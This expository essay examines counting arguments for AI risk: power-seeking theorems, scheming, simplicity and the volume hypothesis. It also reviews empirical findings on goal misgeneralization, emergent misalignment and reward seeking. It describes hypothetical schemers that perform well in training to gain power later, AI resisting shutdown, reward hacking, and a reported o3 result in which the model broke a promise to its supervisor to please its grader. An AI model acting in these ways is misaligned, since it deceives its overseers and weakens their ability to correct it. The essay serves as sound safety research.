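The weakest claim is only that *G* is positive. If *G* is 100, *L* is 50 and the agent doesn't care about people (*H* is 0), it will try only if its chance of success is above one in three. If *H* is 60, the chance must be above about 56%. If *H* is 100 or more, the agent will never try. We can't learn *p* or *L* from a count of goals, and we can learn about *H* only if we know how the goals are distributed.

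Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Bensinger's structured argument includes a possible answer. Agents of similar strength have reasons to trade and compromise, but one that is far stronger than everyone else may take what it wants. In the formula, great strength raises *p* and lowers *L*, so more depends on *H*, and therefore on the goals of the strongest systems. We can't infer from this what those goals will be.

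Thorstad then raises three objections to the theorem about reward functions. One is that the theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, which matters most if an AI is already trying to disempower people. This seems only partly right, because people might need to correct an AI that resisted shutdown for the sake of some harmless project, and they could not easily do so. But he is surely right that resisting shutdown falls far short of taking over the world.

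In his second objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The nine shutdown states in the table work the same way.

A defender could accept this result, but then giving AI systems a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. This is a better answer, but the same reasoning undermines the original count. If nine kinds of sleep are one option, perhaps many of the ways to continue are too. We have to know what an agent cares about before we can count its options.

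The third objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. Thorstad supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. An earlier version of his argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, was among the papers that prompted Tarsney's.

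This objection is strong against anyone who treats the rearrangements as equally likely. But Thorstad also expects a superintelligent AI with imperfect training to conclude reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He allows that badly specified rewards and goal misgeneralization may produce some bad goals, but doubts that those goals would be bad enough. A system could understand human morality well without caring about it, so his expectation also needs evidence about training.

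### Where the distribution would come from

Turner has changed his mind about how useful the theorem is. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Turner (2024) called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them, including the one with the theorem. The essay mainly disputes the claim that most networks that do well in training would be scheming, but he also said that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power.

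He blamed a mistaken picture of reinforcement learning, in which training produces a system that tries to get as much reward as possible. He argued that in practice reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and the finished network doesn't have to aim at reward. An optimal agent for some reward function may therefore be a poor model of what developers produce. In a later note on an old exchange, he wrote that he had been very wrong to defend thinking about optimal policies at all, although he still found the theorems interesting. He still worries about other dangers, including people turning AI systems into autonomous agents and setting them to work on very large projects.

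None of this makes the mathematics wrong. An AI that plans competently towards a distant result has a reason to stay on and acquire resources, however it came to have that aim. Tarsney notes that people already build systems of roughly this kind by giving a language model an objective in ordinary words and letting software carry out the plan the model writes. The relevant goals are then partly the things people ask for, which are nothing like a random sample, since many people would like to own more land and few would ask for the Earth to become a tetrahedron.

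If we count outcomes, each bad future needs its own explanation of how an AI might come to produce it. Instrumental convergence strengthens the counting argument by replacing these explanations with a single mechanism that covers an enormous range of goals, none of which has to involve ill will towards people. The AI only has to be ambitious, care too little about us and have a good chance of getting its way. So someone might reasonably worry about an AI without having any idea what it will want.

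But in one of Gallow's examples, an AI is told to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible, and stopping to gather resources first would only make it late. AIs with goals like this are possible, as are AIs that would try to conquer the world, so the argument needs a reason to expect enough of the second kind. The theorem cannot provide one, because its model takes the reward function as given and doesn't include training, which might make some goals more likely than others.

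## Counting trained neural networks

The last version of the counting argument counts only the networks that do well in training, and its conclusion is that most of them would be scheming. Good test results would not refute this argument, because a scheming network gets good results too.

### Two arguments for expecting schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) sets out this argument in detail, along with Carlsmith's doubts about it. He defines a "schemer" as a system that understands how its developers are training it and tries to score well so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training rewards results. Carlsmith describes four kinds of system that would score well.

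| Kind of system | What it aims at | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins during the episode | Coins are its goal |
| Misgeneralised system | Something that nearly always goes with coins | Pursuing its goal also brings in coins |
| Reward seeker | The reward itself | Coins earn reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or happiness over all time | A good score now may help it gain power later |

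Carlsmith gives what he calls the strict counting argument for expecting training to produce a schemer. A schemer can score well with almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, as long as scheming would help achieve it, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. So more schemers than non-schemers score well, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The counting argument for scheming is better than the plain count of outcomes because it accounts for selection. Its premise is that schemers outnumber all other systems even among those that pass selection.

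Still, Carlsmith doesn't think the conclusion follows directly. It would follow if training were equally likely to produce each individual network that scores well, but schemers differ from other systems in ways that might affect training. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. When we don't know his tastes, it is unclear whether to spread our probability evenly over restaurants or over cuisines.

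Training might not produce a schemer even if schemer-like goals are an enormous majority. Carlsmith supposes there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that scores well. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps could overcome this majority, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But the steps help only if they favour non-schemers. If both kinds of system score equally well, a million steps of selection for high scores could leave the ratio unchanged. Carlsmith thinks schemers may score slightly worse, since they have to spend some effort working out when to behave.

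Carlsmith is instead moved by a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid them all. The number of goals still matters in this version. Carlsmith would not give much weight to the possibility that a system behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that is just one peculiar motive.

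He admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal". He also suspects that he may take scheming seriously partly because the people around him do. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if they produced a somewhat better than human system that had coherent goals and understood its situation.

### The same argument about memorisation

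Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the strict argument. A network computes a function, which is a rule that gives an output for every input. To generalise, or do well on examples it has not seen before, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only memorises its training examples can give almost any output for other inputs. So more functions memorise than generalise, and by the strict argument's reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that memorises.

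Their example uses an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained networks to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that assign one of these sums to each pair is therefore 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The training set contained 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all of them right is only about 4,267 digits shorter.

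A function picked at random from those that remain would get about 5,000 of the other 100 million problems right. The share of these functions that would get more than half right is about one in a number with 185 million digits. Yet the trained networks generalised to problems they had not seen. By the same count, larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better if developers adjust the training to suit the width.

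*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang et al., 2020) showed that networks can compute the bad functions. It "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks were almost perfect on the ordinary training examples but little better than guessing on new ones. In one task with two possible answers, they got less than 53% of new examples right, while a network trained in the ordinary way got 98.5% right. The poisoned networks usually had similar parameters to the networks that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training misses bad solutions that are nearby. But gradient descent did find them once the objective favoured them, which is a reason to worry about objectives that accidentally reward bad behaviour.

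The parody seems to refute the strict argument if that argument counts functions. It gives much less evidence about scheming, because developers notice when a memorising network fails on new examples, whereas a schemer would pass the same test. One commenter added that researchers had to work out how to train networks that don't overfit, or memorise at the expense of new examples. Today's success therefore doesn't show that it was foolish to expect trouble at the start, and developers may not get a second attempt with scheming.

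Carlsmith's reply returned to Bob, whose city now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that he had Chinese food is about 91% if we spread it evenly over restaurants and 33% if we spread it over cuisines, and Carlsmith would put it fairly high. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, though the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly suggested that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this tells us much about dinner. It would tell us more if Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants. By analogy, critics need to show that whatever leads training away from memorisation also leads it away from scheming.

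Carlsmith is right that this further step is missing. But the golf suggests that Bob doesn't pick places at random, so the number of Chinese restaurants is a poorer guide than it first appeared. In the addition example, the count was wrong by a factor with 185 million digits, so we should doubt similar counts until someone explains what went wrong.

Belrose and Pope have given two explanations for why the arguments fail. In their published essay, they blame the principle of indifference. In an unpublished draft, which Turner quoted at length in his 2024 memo, they say that both arguments are "counting the wrong things". Turner concluded that the arguments provide roughly no evidence that ordinary training will produce schemers, but added that he was not arguing that AI is easy to make safe. If the arguments fail because they count the wrong things, a defender can try counting something else.

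### Counting settings instead of functions

Many different settings of a network's numbers can compute the same function. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that the parody goes wrong by ignoring this. He imagined a learner that receives a set of points along a straight line. Many different programs draw that line, because we can add any amount of useless material to a program without changing what it does. We have to count all of these programs, rather than count the line once and compare it with the endless ways to memorise the points and do something else in between. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, also defended a corrected count in the comments.

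Suppose, for example, that a program is a string of 1,000 ones and zeros. A rule that generalises takes up the first 100 digits, and the computer ignores the other 900. A program that memorises needs 600 digits for its table of training examples, and the remaining 400 determine what it does with all other inputs.

| What we count | Generalises | Memorises |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| Programs | 2⁹⁰⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ |

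If we count functions, memorising wins by an astronomical margin. If we count programs, generalising wins by an even larger one. In general, when a behaviour needs *k* of the 1,000 digits, the number of programs that produce it is

**2¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ**

so each extra digit halves the number. Counting programs equally therefore amounts to weighting behaviours by their simplicity, and it predicts that learners will generalise. The parody doesn't touch this version of the argument.

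Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, later applied the same reasoning to goals. He sees the counting argument and the argument from simplicity as two ways of making the same point. A list of all possible goals, starting with "aardvark" and "abacus", is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" takes less space to write than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after "the goal is" and reads whatever junk comes next will have a random goal, and will save the space needed to specify a good one.

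Memorising doesn't save space this way, because the table of examples takes up room. A capable schemer needs no table, because it can work out the right answer to each problem and give it to further its goal. So Byrnes can accept that training finds networks that generalise and still expect a bad goal. He limited this argument to systems capable of such scheming, and wasn't sure it was a good way to think about the best language models of the time.

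People disagreed somewhat about whether defenders had been counting settings all along. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger compared kinds of AI to Christians. A "Christ" has the intended goals built in, a "Martin Luther" follows a description of them as Luther followed the Bible, and a "Blaise Pascal" behaves well because of what it expects to gain. Hubinger said there was essentially only one Christ. A critic asked how this could be a count of settings, since a vast number of settings would produce the same Christ. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level.

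Belrose said in the same discussion that she knew of no mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming, only informal comparisons of this kind. She also denied that a theory about computer programs was the right one for neural networks. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight proof that networks are likely to be deceptive, but defended the basic style of reasoning. Turner thought a repaired argument would have to compare how much of the space of all possible settings is taken up by scheming and non-scheming networks, and that nobody understood those settings well enough to do this.

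### Does training follow the count of settings?

Counting settings helps predict what training will produce only if gradient descent tends to find a behaviour more often when more settings produce it. Researchers call this assumption the volume hypothesis, because the settings that produce a behaviour occupy a region in the space of all possible settings, and the region's volume measures how many there are.

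Before training begins, developers set a network's numbers at random. In principle, we could do this repeatedly and keep only the networks that happen to fit the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2021) presents evidence that ordinary training produces each function about as often as this procedure would. Carlsmith describes related experiments on networks that turned a string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. Random settings produced simple functions more often than complicated ones, where a function counted as simple if the list of its outputs was easy to compress by a standard measure.

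*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2022) tested "Guess & Check", which draws random settings for a network until one fits the training data well enough. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Random guessing doesn't favour any of the settings that fit over the others, so this result suggests that much of the bias towards solutions that generalise comes from how networks are organised.

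Guessing would be hopeless for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, worked out how hopeless for Pythia 31M, a very small model with about 31 million numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained network and choose a random direction, which means a particular way of changing all its numbers at once.
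2. Move in that direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small fixed amount.
3. Repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into an estimate of the region's volume.
4. Give more weight to the parts of the region where random starting settings are more likely to fall.

The third step is difficult because volume grows quickly with distance. In a space of *n* dimensions, a direction that is twice as long contributes 2ⁿ times as much. When *n* is in the millions, a few very long directions account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. The simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often in directions where behaviour changes slowly, which they identified from records that common training software already keeps. They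 still don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

For Pythia 31M, the estimated chance was 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is about the chance of guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row, and corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of selection. The estimate covers only networks that behave almost exactly like this one, so the chance of getting some equally good model would be higher. Even so, developers trained Pythia 31M without trouble. Under the volume hypothesis, the chance that training produces a network depends on how rare it is compared with others that fit the data.

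Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison between two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one trained in the ordinary way and one "poisoned" with a penalty for doing well on a separate set of pictures. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller region than the ordinary one, as the hypothesis predicts. But its region had been larger for much of training, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, around when its results on the separate set began to differ sharply from its results on other new pictures.

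The researchers also found the difference in volume when they measured it using only ordinary training pictures, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope such measurements may one day help detect scheming or other hidden behaviour. But the experiment did not include a network that conceals a goal, which is quite different from one that does badly on new pictures.

Scherlis and Belrose call these results "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis, but the results don't confirm any particular version of it. In the strongest version, gradient descent is exactly equivalent to sampling settings at random, given the starting probabilities and the data. They think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent settles much faster in some directions than in others. They also suggest that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that often learns faster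 but generalises worse, may partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from having more settings.

A raw count of functions is a very bad guide to what training produces, and a count of settings seems much better, at least for the small networks and simple tasks that researchers have studied. But those were tasks such as classifying pictures and predicting text, and the experiments did not measure how much space different goals take up, which the argument about scheming depends on.

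### Which goals are simple for a network?

One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) tried to argue for danger directly by counting a model's possible settings. The commenter imagined an absurdly large language model, with a quadrillion layers, and every possible setting of its parameters. Some settings would make the model superintelligent, the commenter said, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would also make it friendly. The commenter thought that making the friendly settings likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the probabilities of the settings.

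The essay's author replied with a similar count of DNA. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution has produced legs on many intelligent animals, because legs are useful. We don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that favours not killing people, as evolution favoured legs. The author accepted that a count of settings is a reasonable starting point, but thought it should affect our views less the further it is from how developers train systems.

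A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay made the related objection that once we weight goals by simplicity, the result of the count depends on the weights. Defenders of the counting argument can fairly say that they always meant a weighted count, but then they need to show that the weights favour bad goals.

The earlier example with strings of digits helps to show what they would need. Suppose that specifying a good goal takes *g* more digits than leaving the goal open, and that the reasoning a schemer needs takes *s* more digits than a non-schemer's. Then

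**log₂(schemers ÷ non-schemers) = *g* − *s***

If *g* is 50 and *s* is 20, schemers outnumber non-schemers by about a billion to one. If *s* is 60 instead, non-schemers outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one. The number of possible bad goals affects this ratio only through its effect on *g*.

People who think *g* is large usually point out that human values are complicated. Carlsmith replies that any very capable system, schemer or not, will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward to understand the world. A good goal then only has to pick out a concept the system already has. If there were a million concepts, picking one would take about 20 binary digits. The goal that developers train for may also be simple, like collecting gold coins. Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that predicting the next word of a text is about as simple as the simplest long-term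 goals, which is partly why he is more optimistic about the first stage of a language model's training. A system with a simple goal may still do harm even if it isn't a schemer.

There is a similar disagreement about *s*. A schemer has to work out that a good score serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it would do better to stop cooperating. Carlsmith thinks this may take up some of the network's numbers as well as time, and guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal. Developers might be able to increase the disadvantage, for example by giving systems less time to think.

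Byrnes answers that we are discussing systems powerful enough to plan and deceive, so we have already assumed that training produced these abilities, and a schemer would need nothing extra to have them. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system must keep track of both the truth and its story, but thinks this may matter very little. His argument assumes that a system able to deceive needs little more to do so habitually. But many people can plan an elaborate fraud and never consider it, so the ability and the habit may have quite different requirements.

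The meaning of "simple" is also unclear. Carlsmith distinguishes two main senses. One is the length of an ordinary computer program that does what the network does, and the other is how many of its own numbers the network uses for the job. He finds the second more relevant, because a network that uses fewer numbers for one job has more left over for others, which should improve its score. He warns against a third sense, in which "simple" just means "likely". Training would then favour simple networks by definition, which gives us no information about goals.

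He adds a reason to doubt that evidence about simple functions carries over to goals. A preference for simple patterns helps a network predict the world because many patterns in the world are simple. Unless some version of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for the network to discover, so a preference for simple goals would not improve its accuracy in the same way. Training might still produce such a preference, but this would need separate evidence.

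Belrose and Pope also parodied the argument from simplicity. A memorising network could give the same answer to everything outside the training examples, which is a very simple rule, so the argument seems to imply that networks will memorise too. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different rule doesn't sound simple. This is a good reply, since the network would need to store both rules and a way to tell when to switch.

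Belrose and Pope note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. Its behaviour can be described as following one rule in training and a very different one later, or as pursuing the same goal throughout by the best available means. Which description is simpler for a network depends on how networks store goals, if they store them at all.

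### Whether a network has a separate goal

The calculation with *g* and *s* assumes that a system has a separate "goal slot", as does Hubinger's simplified analysis. That analysis adds up the complexity of a system's picture of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and varies only the goal.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce anything like this. Networks generally do better when trained as a whole for a task than when assembled from separately trained parts. Belrose and Pope also quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that keeping goals fully separate is inefficient. A system that could switch to any goal would have to retain a lot of information that is useless for its current one, and could not take shortcuts that work only for its current task.

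Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit goal inside a system may not explain much about what the system does. Imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for plans for an operation, uses a second program to score each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. Its goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits. If it considered an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope would expect it to find ones that fool the scoring program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever without operating on anybody, rather than to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The scoring program learned what risky plans looked like from past records, and blackmail is unlikely to get an extremely low score.

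The planner would be useless but not a schemer. The example is less reassuring about systems that choose actions by predicting their real consequences, because a useless plan is less likely to score well on accurate predictions than on superficial features. Belrose and Pope expect the scoring systems that arise inside trained networks to resemble the one in the example, and researchers could investigate whether they do.

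Their other example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not have made frogs aim at flies instead of small black dots, because the two nearly always appeared together in the frog's surroundings. Belrose and Pope think this shows the mistake of assuming that the frog must have an exact goal inside it. They say that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that the same is true of training. One critic cited the very low birth rates in South Korea and China as a case where evolved creatures no longer behave as selection would favour. The worry about AI is also mostly about situations that did not arise in training, where a difference like the one between flies and dots may matter even if the AI has no exact goal.

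Carlsmith replied that people sometimes do have goals in a fairly robust sense. Someone who buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there has some representation of that aim and of how the ticket serves it. An AI that planned this way would have enough of a goal to scheme, whether or not the goal sat in a separate slot. Another commenter gave the example of a chess program, which we could describe with a giant table of its moves in each position, but which is much easier to predict if we say it is trying to win. Carlsmith agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for systems that have goals only in some looser sense.

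Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1%. Carlsmith's estimate is 25%, but it applies only to systems that already have coherent goals and understand their situation. This condition may account for part of the gap, since someone who thought training rarely produced such systems could accept his figure and still give a much lower one for AI systems in general.

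Belrose and Pope also mentioned more direct evidence about training. For instance, modern networks behave rather like collections of shallower networks, which may make it hard for them to carry out the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This argument is weaker for systems that write out their reasoning before they act, because each written step can build on earlier ones. Carlsmith said he was more interested in this kind of evidence than in the philosophical merits of counting arguments. A count is useful only to someone who knows very little about what training favours. If we learn that Bob loves Mexican food and can't stand Chinese, the thousand Chinese restaurants should hardly affect our guess about where he'll eat.

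## What AI training has been found to produce

Even without the counting argument, we can expect an AI to have large bad effects. If developers give a powerful system an objective that leaves out something people care about, the system may sacrifice that thing to get more of what the objective includes.

### What the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the general point that when a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad. Thorstad quotes an example of Russell's that resembles Soares's machine for ending cancer. In Russell's example, a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person several tumours, because this is the fastest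 way to test its drugs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing them all forever. The robot ignores any attribute missing from its objective, without any ill will towards the person.

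Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because these are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The robot might then take it through these stages:

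| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot's score rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Someone who watched only the first half would conclude that the objective was good.

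The damage is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. The theorem says what happens without such a limit:

**However low a level of welfare we name, full optimisation of an incomplete objective will eventually bring welfare down to it, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.**

This holds if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Suppose there are two attributes, *a* and *b*, whose sum can't exceed zero, and welfare is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ. When both are zero, welfare is −2. A robot that cares only about *a* might raise it to 10 by lowering *b* to −10, which reduces welfare to about −1,024. If *b* can fall to −20, welfare can drop to about minus a million. Welfare falls this far because each extra unit of *a* adds less to it than the one before, while each unit taken from *b* subtracts more.

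This is a better reason than a count of outcomes to expect bad effects, because it describes a process that leads to them. In the odds formula, it would make the average bad outcome more likely than the average good one.

However, the theorem assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot leaves every omitted attribute as it was, any gain in its score is a real gain, though it is hard to require this for attributes nobody has listed. They prove that people can instead guarantee progress by revising the objective to list whichever attributes matter most at the time, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. On the website, revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, when the designers should stop or choose again. This approach works only if the robot changes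 the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with other work on limiting how hard an AI optimises.

The theorem also applies to a system that optimises the objective people gave it, which a trained network may not do. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent system would need such primitive instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained why. This is good evidence that language models can fill in much of what an instruction leaves out, but weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task when nobody is asking about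 the ethics.

### The agent that ran right

A system can also go wrong when it is trained on exactly the objective the developers wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers then placed the coin randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

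In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of the test levels. A program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins by accident.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training level, so scores on those levels could not have revealed the problem. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level.

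People who worry about AI cite the experiment because the reward was correct and the agent was competent, yet it still learned the wrong goal. Their critics cite the 2% result. An enormous number of rules also fit the mixed training levels, such as seeking the coin in exactly those levels and running right in all others. Someone who expected training to pick among these rules at random would have expected the mixed levels not to correct the agent's goal. Even the original mistake was far from random, because "go right" is about the simplest rule that works. Langosco and colleagues expect that when a system learns a wrong goal, that goal will be easier to learn than the intended one, because it is simpler or brings success more often.

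Both sides seem to be right about what they cite, but how reassuring the fix is depends on whether developers can repeat it. The researchers knew they had to vary the coin's position. In another game, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Spreading the cheese over a wider region helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and developers of a real product might not think to check.

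Some conditions are also very hard to vary. For example, developers can't give a system a real chance to seize power in 2% of its training.

The CoinRun agent is also a small piece of evidence in the dispute over whether networks have a separate goal. The researchers found that the part of its network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted reward had learned to value a location. There may be no exact answer to what the goal of the whole network was.

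Thorstad doubts that goal misgeneralization would lead to catastrophe, partly because many of the examples involve simple systems. An agent that knows only a game with keys and chests may learn to hoard keys, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. He expects systems trained on very varied material to make fewer such errors. Experiments on language models provide some support for this, but they have also revealed new kinds of error.

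### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model a set of questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and some of these said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave almost no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

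The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Training on apparent sabotage seems to have made the model behave more like a character who would sabotage people.

Researchers later found something similar in a more ordinary setting. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that other researchers have shown that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more in unrelated situations. Changing the instructions during training so that the cheating no longer violates them reduces this effect but doesn't always prevent it.

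These results are worrying because they suggest that a fault in training can spread to other behavior. They also fit poorly with the idea that training picks at random from all the networks that fit the data, because then there would be no particular reason for a model that writes insecure code to also want to enslave people. The model's bad traits seem to occur together, as they often do in fictional villains, and if so, its good traits may too.

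### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim at whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. This is hard to measure because a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

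Their method sets the two apart by changing what the model believes:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which say that the grader prefers one behaviour and that the developers or users prefer the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

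If R is the rate of a behaviour, the result is

**gap = R(grader wants it, developers don't) − R(developers want it, grader doesn't)**

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

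They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
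|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the model would break its promise early in training, and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. The choice was often explicit in the late model's written reasoning. During training, the model also became more likely to side with the grader, on average, across 14 sets of programming tasks that tested harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

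This is a reward seeker, one of the four kinds of system in Carlsmith's classification and distinct from a schemer. The method can't always distinguish the two, because a model might please the grader as an end in itself or to gain something later. So the result shows that training can teach a model to side with its grader against its developers, but not that training produced a schemer.

The fix that worked in CoinRun may not work on a reward seeker. Moving the coin separated the goal of reaching it from the goal of running right, because an agent that just ran right no longer got the reward. If developers correct the grader, a reward seeker will follow the corrected grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training would be enough to remove reward seeking.

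It is not yet clear how general the finding is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a small project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

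### Why some traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for explaining such results. Teun van der Weij and co-authors, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, separate the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure each one. They tested the framework on several models and training methods.

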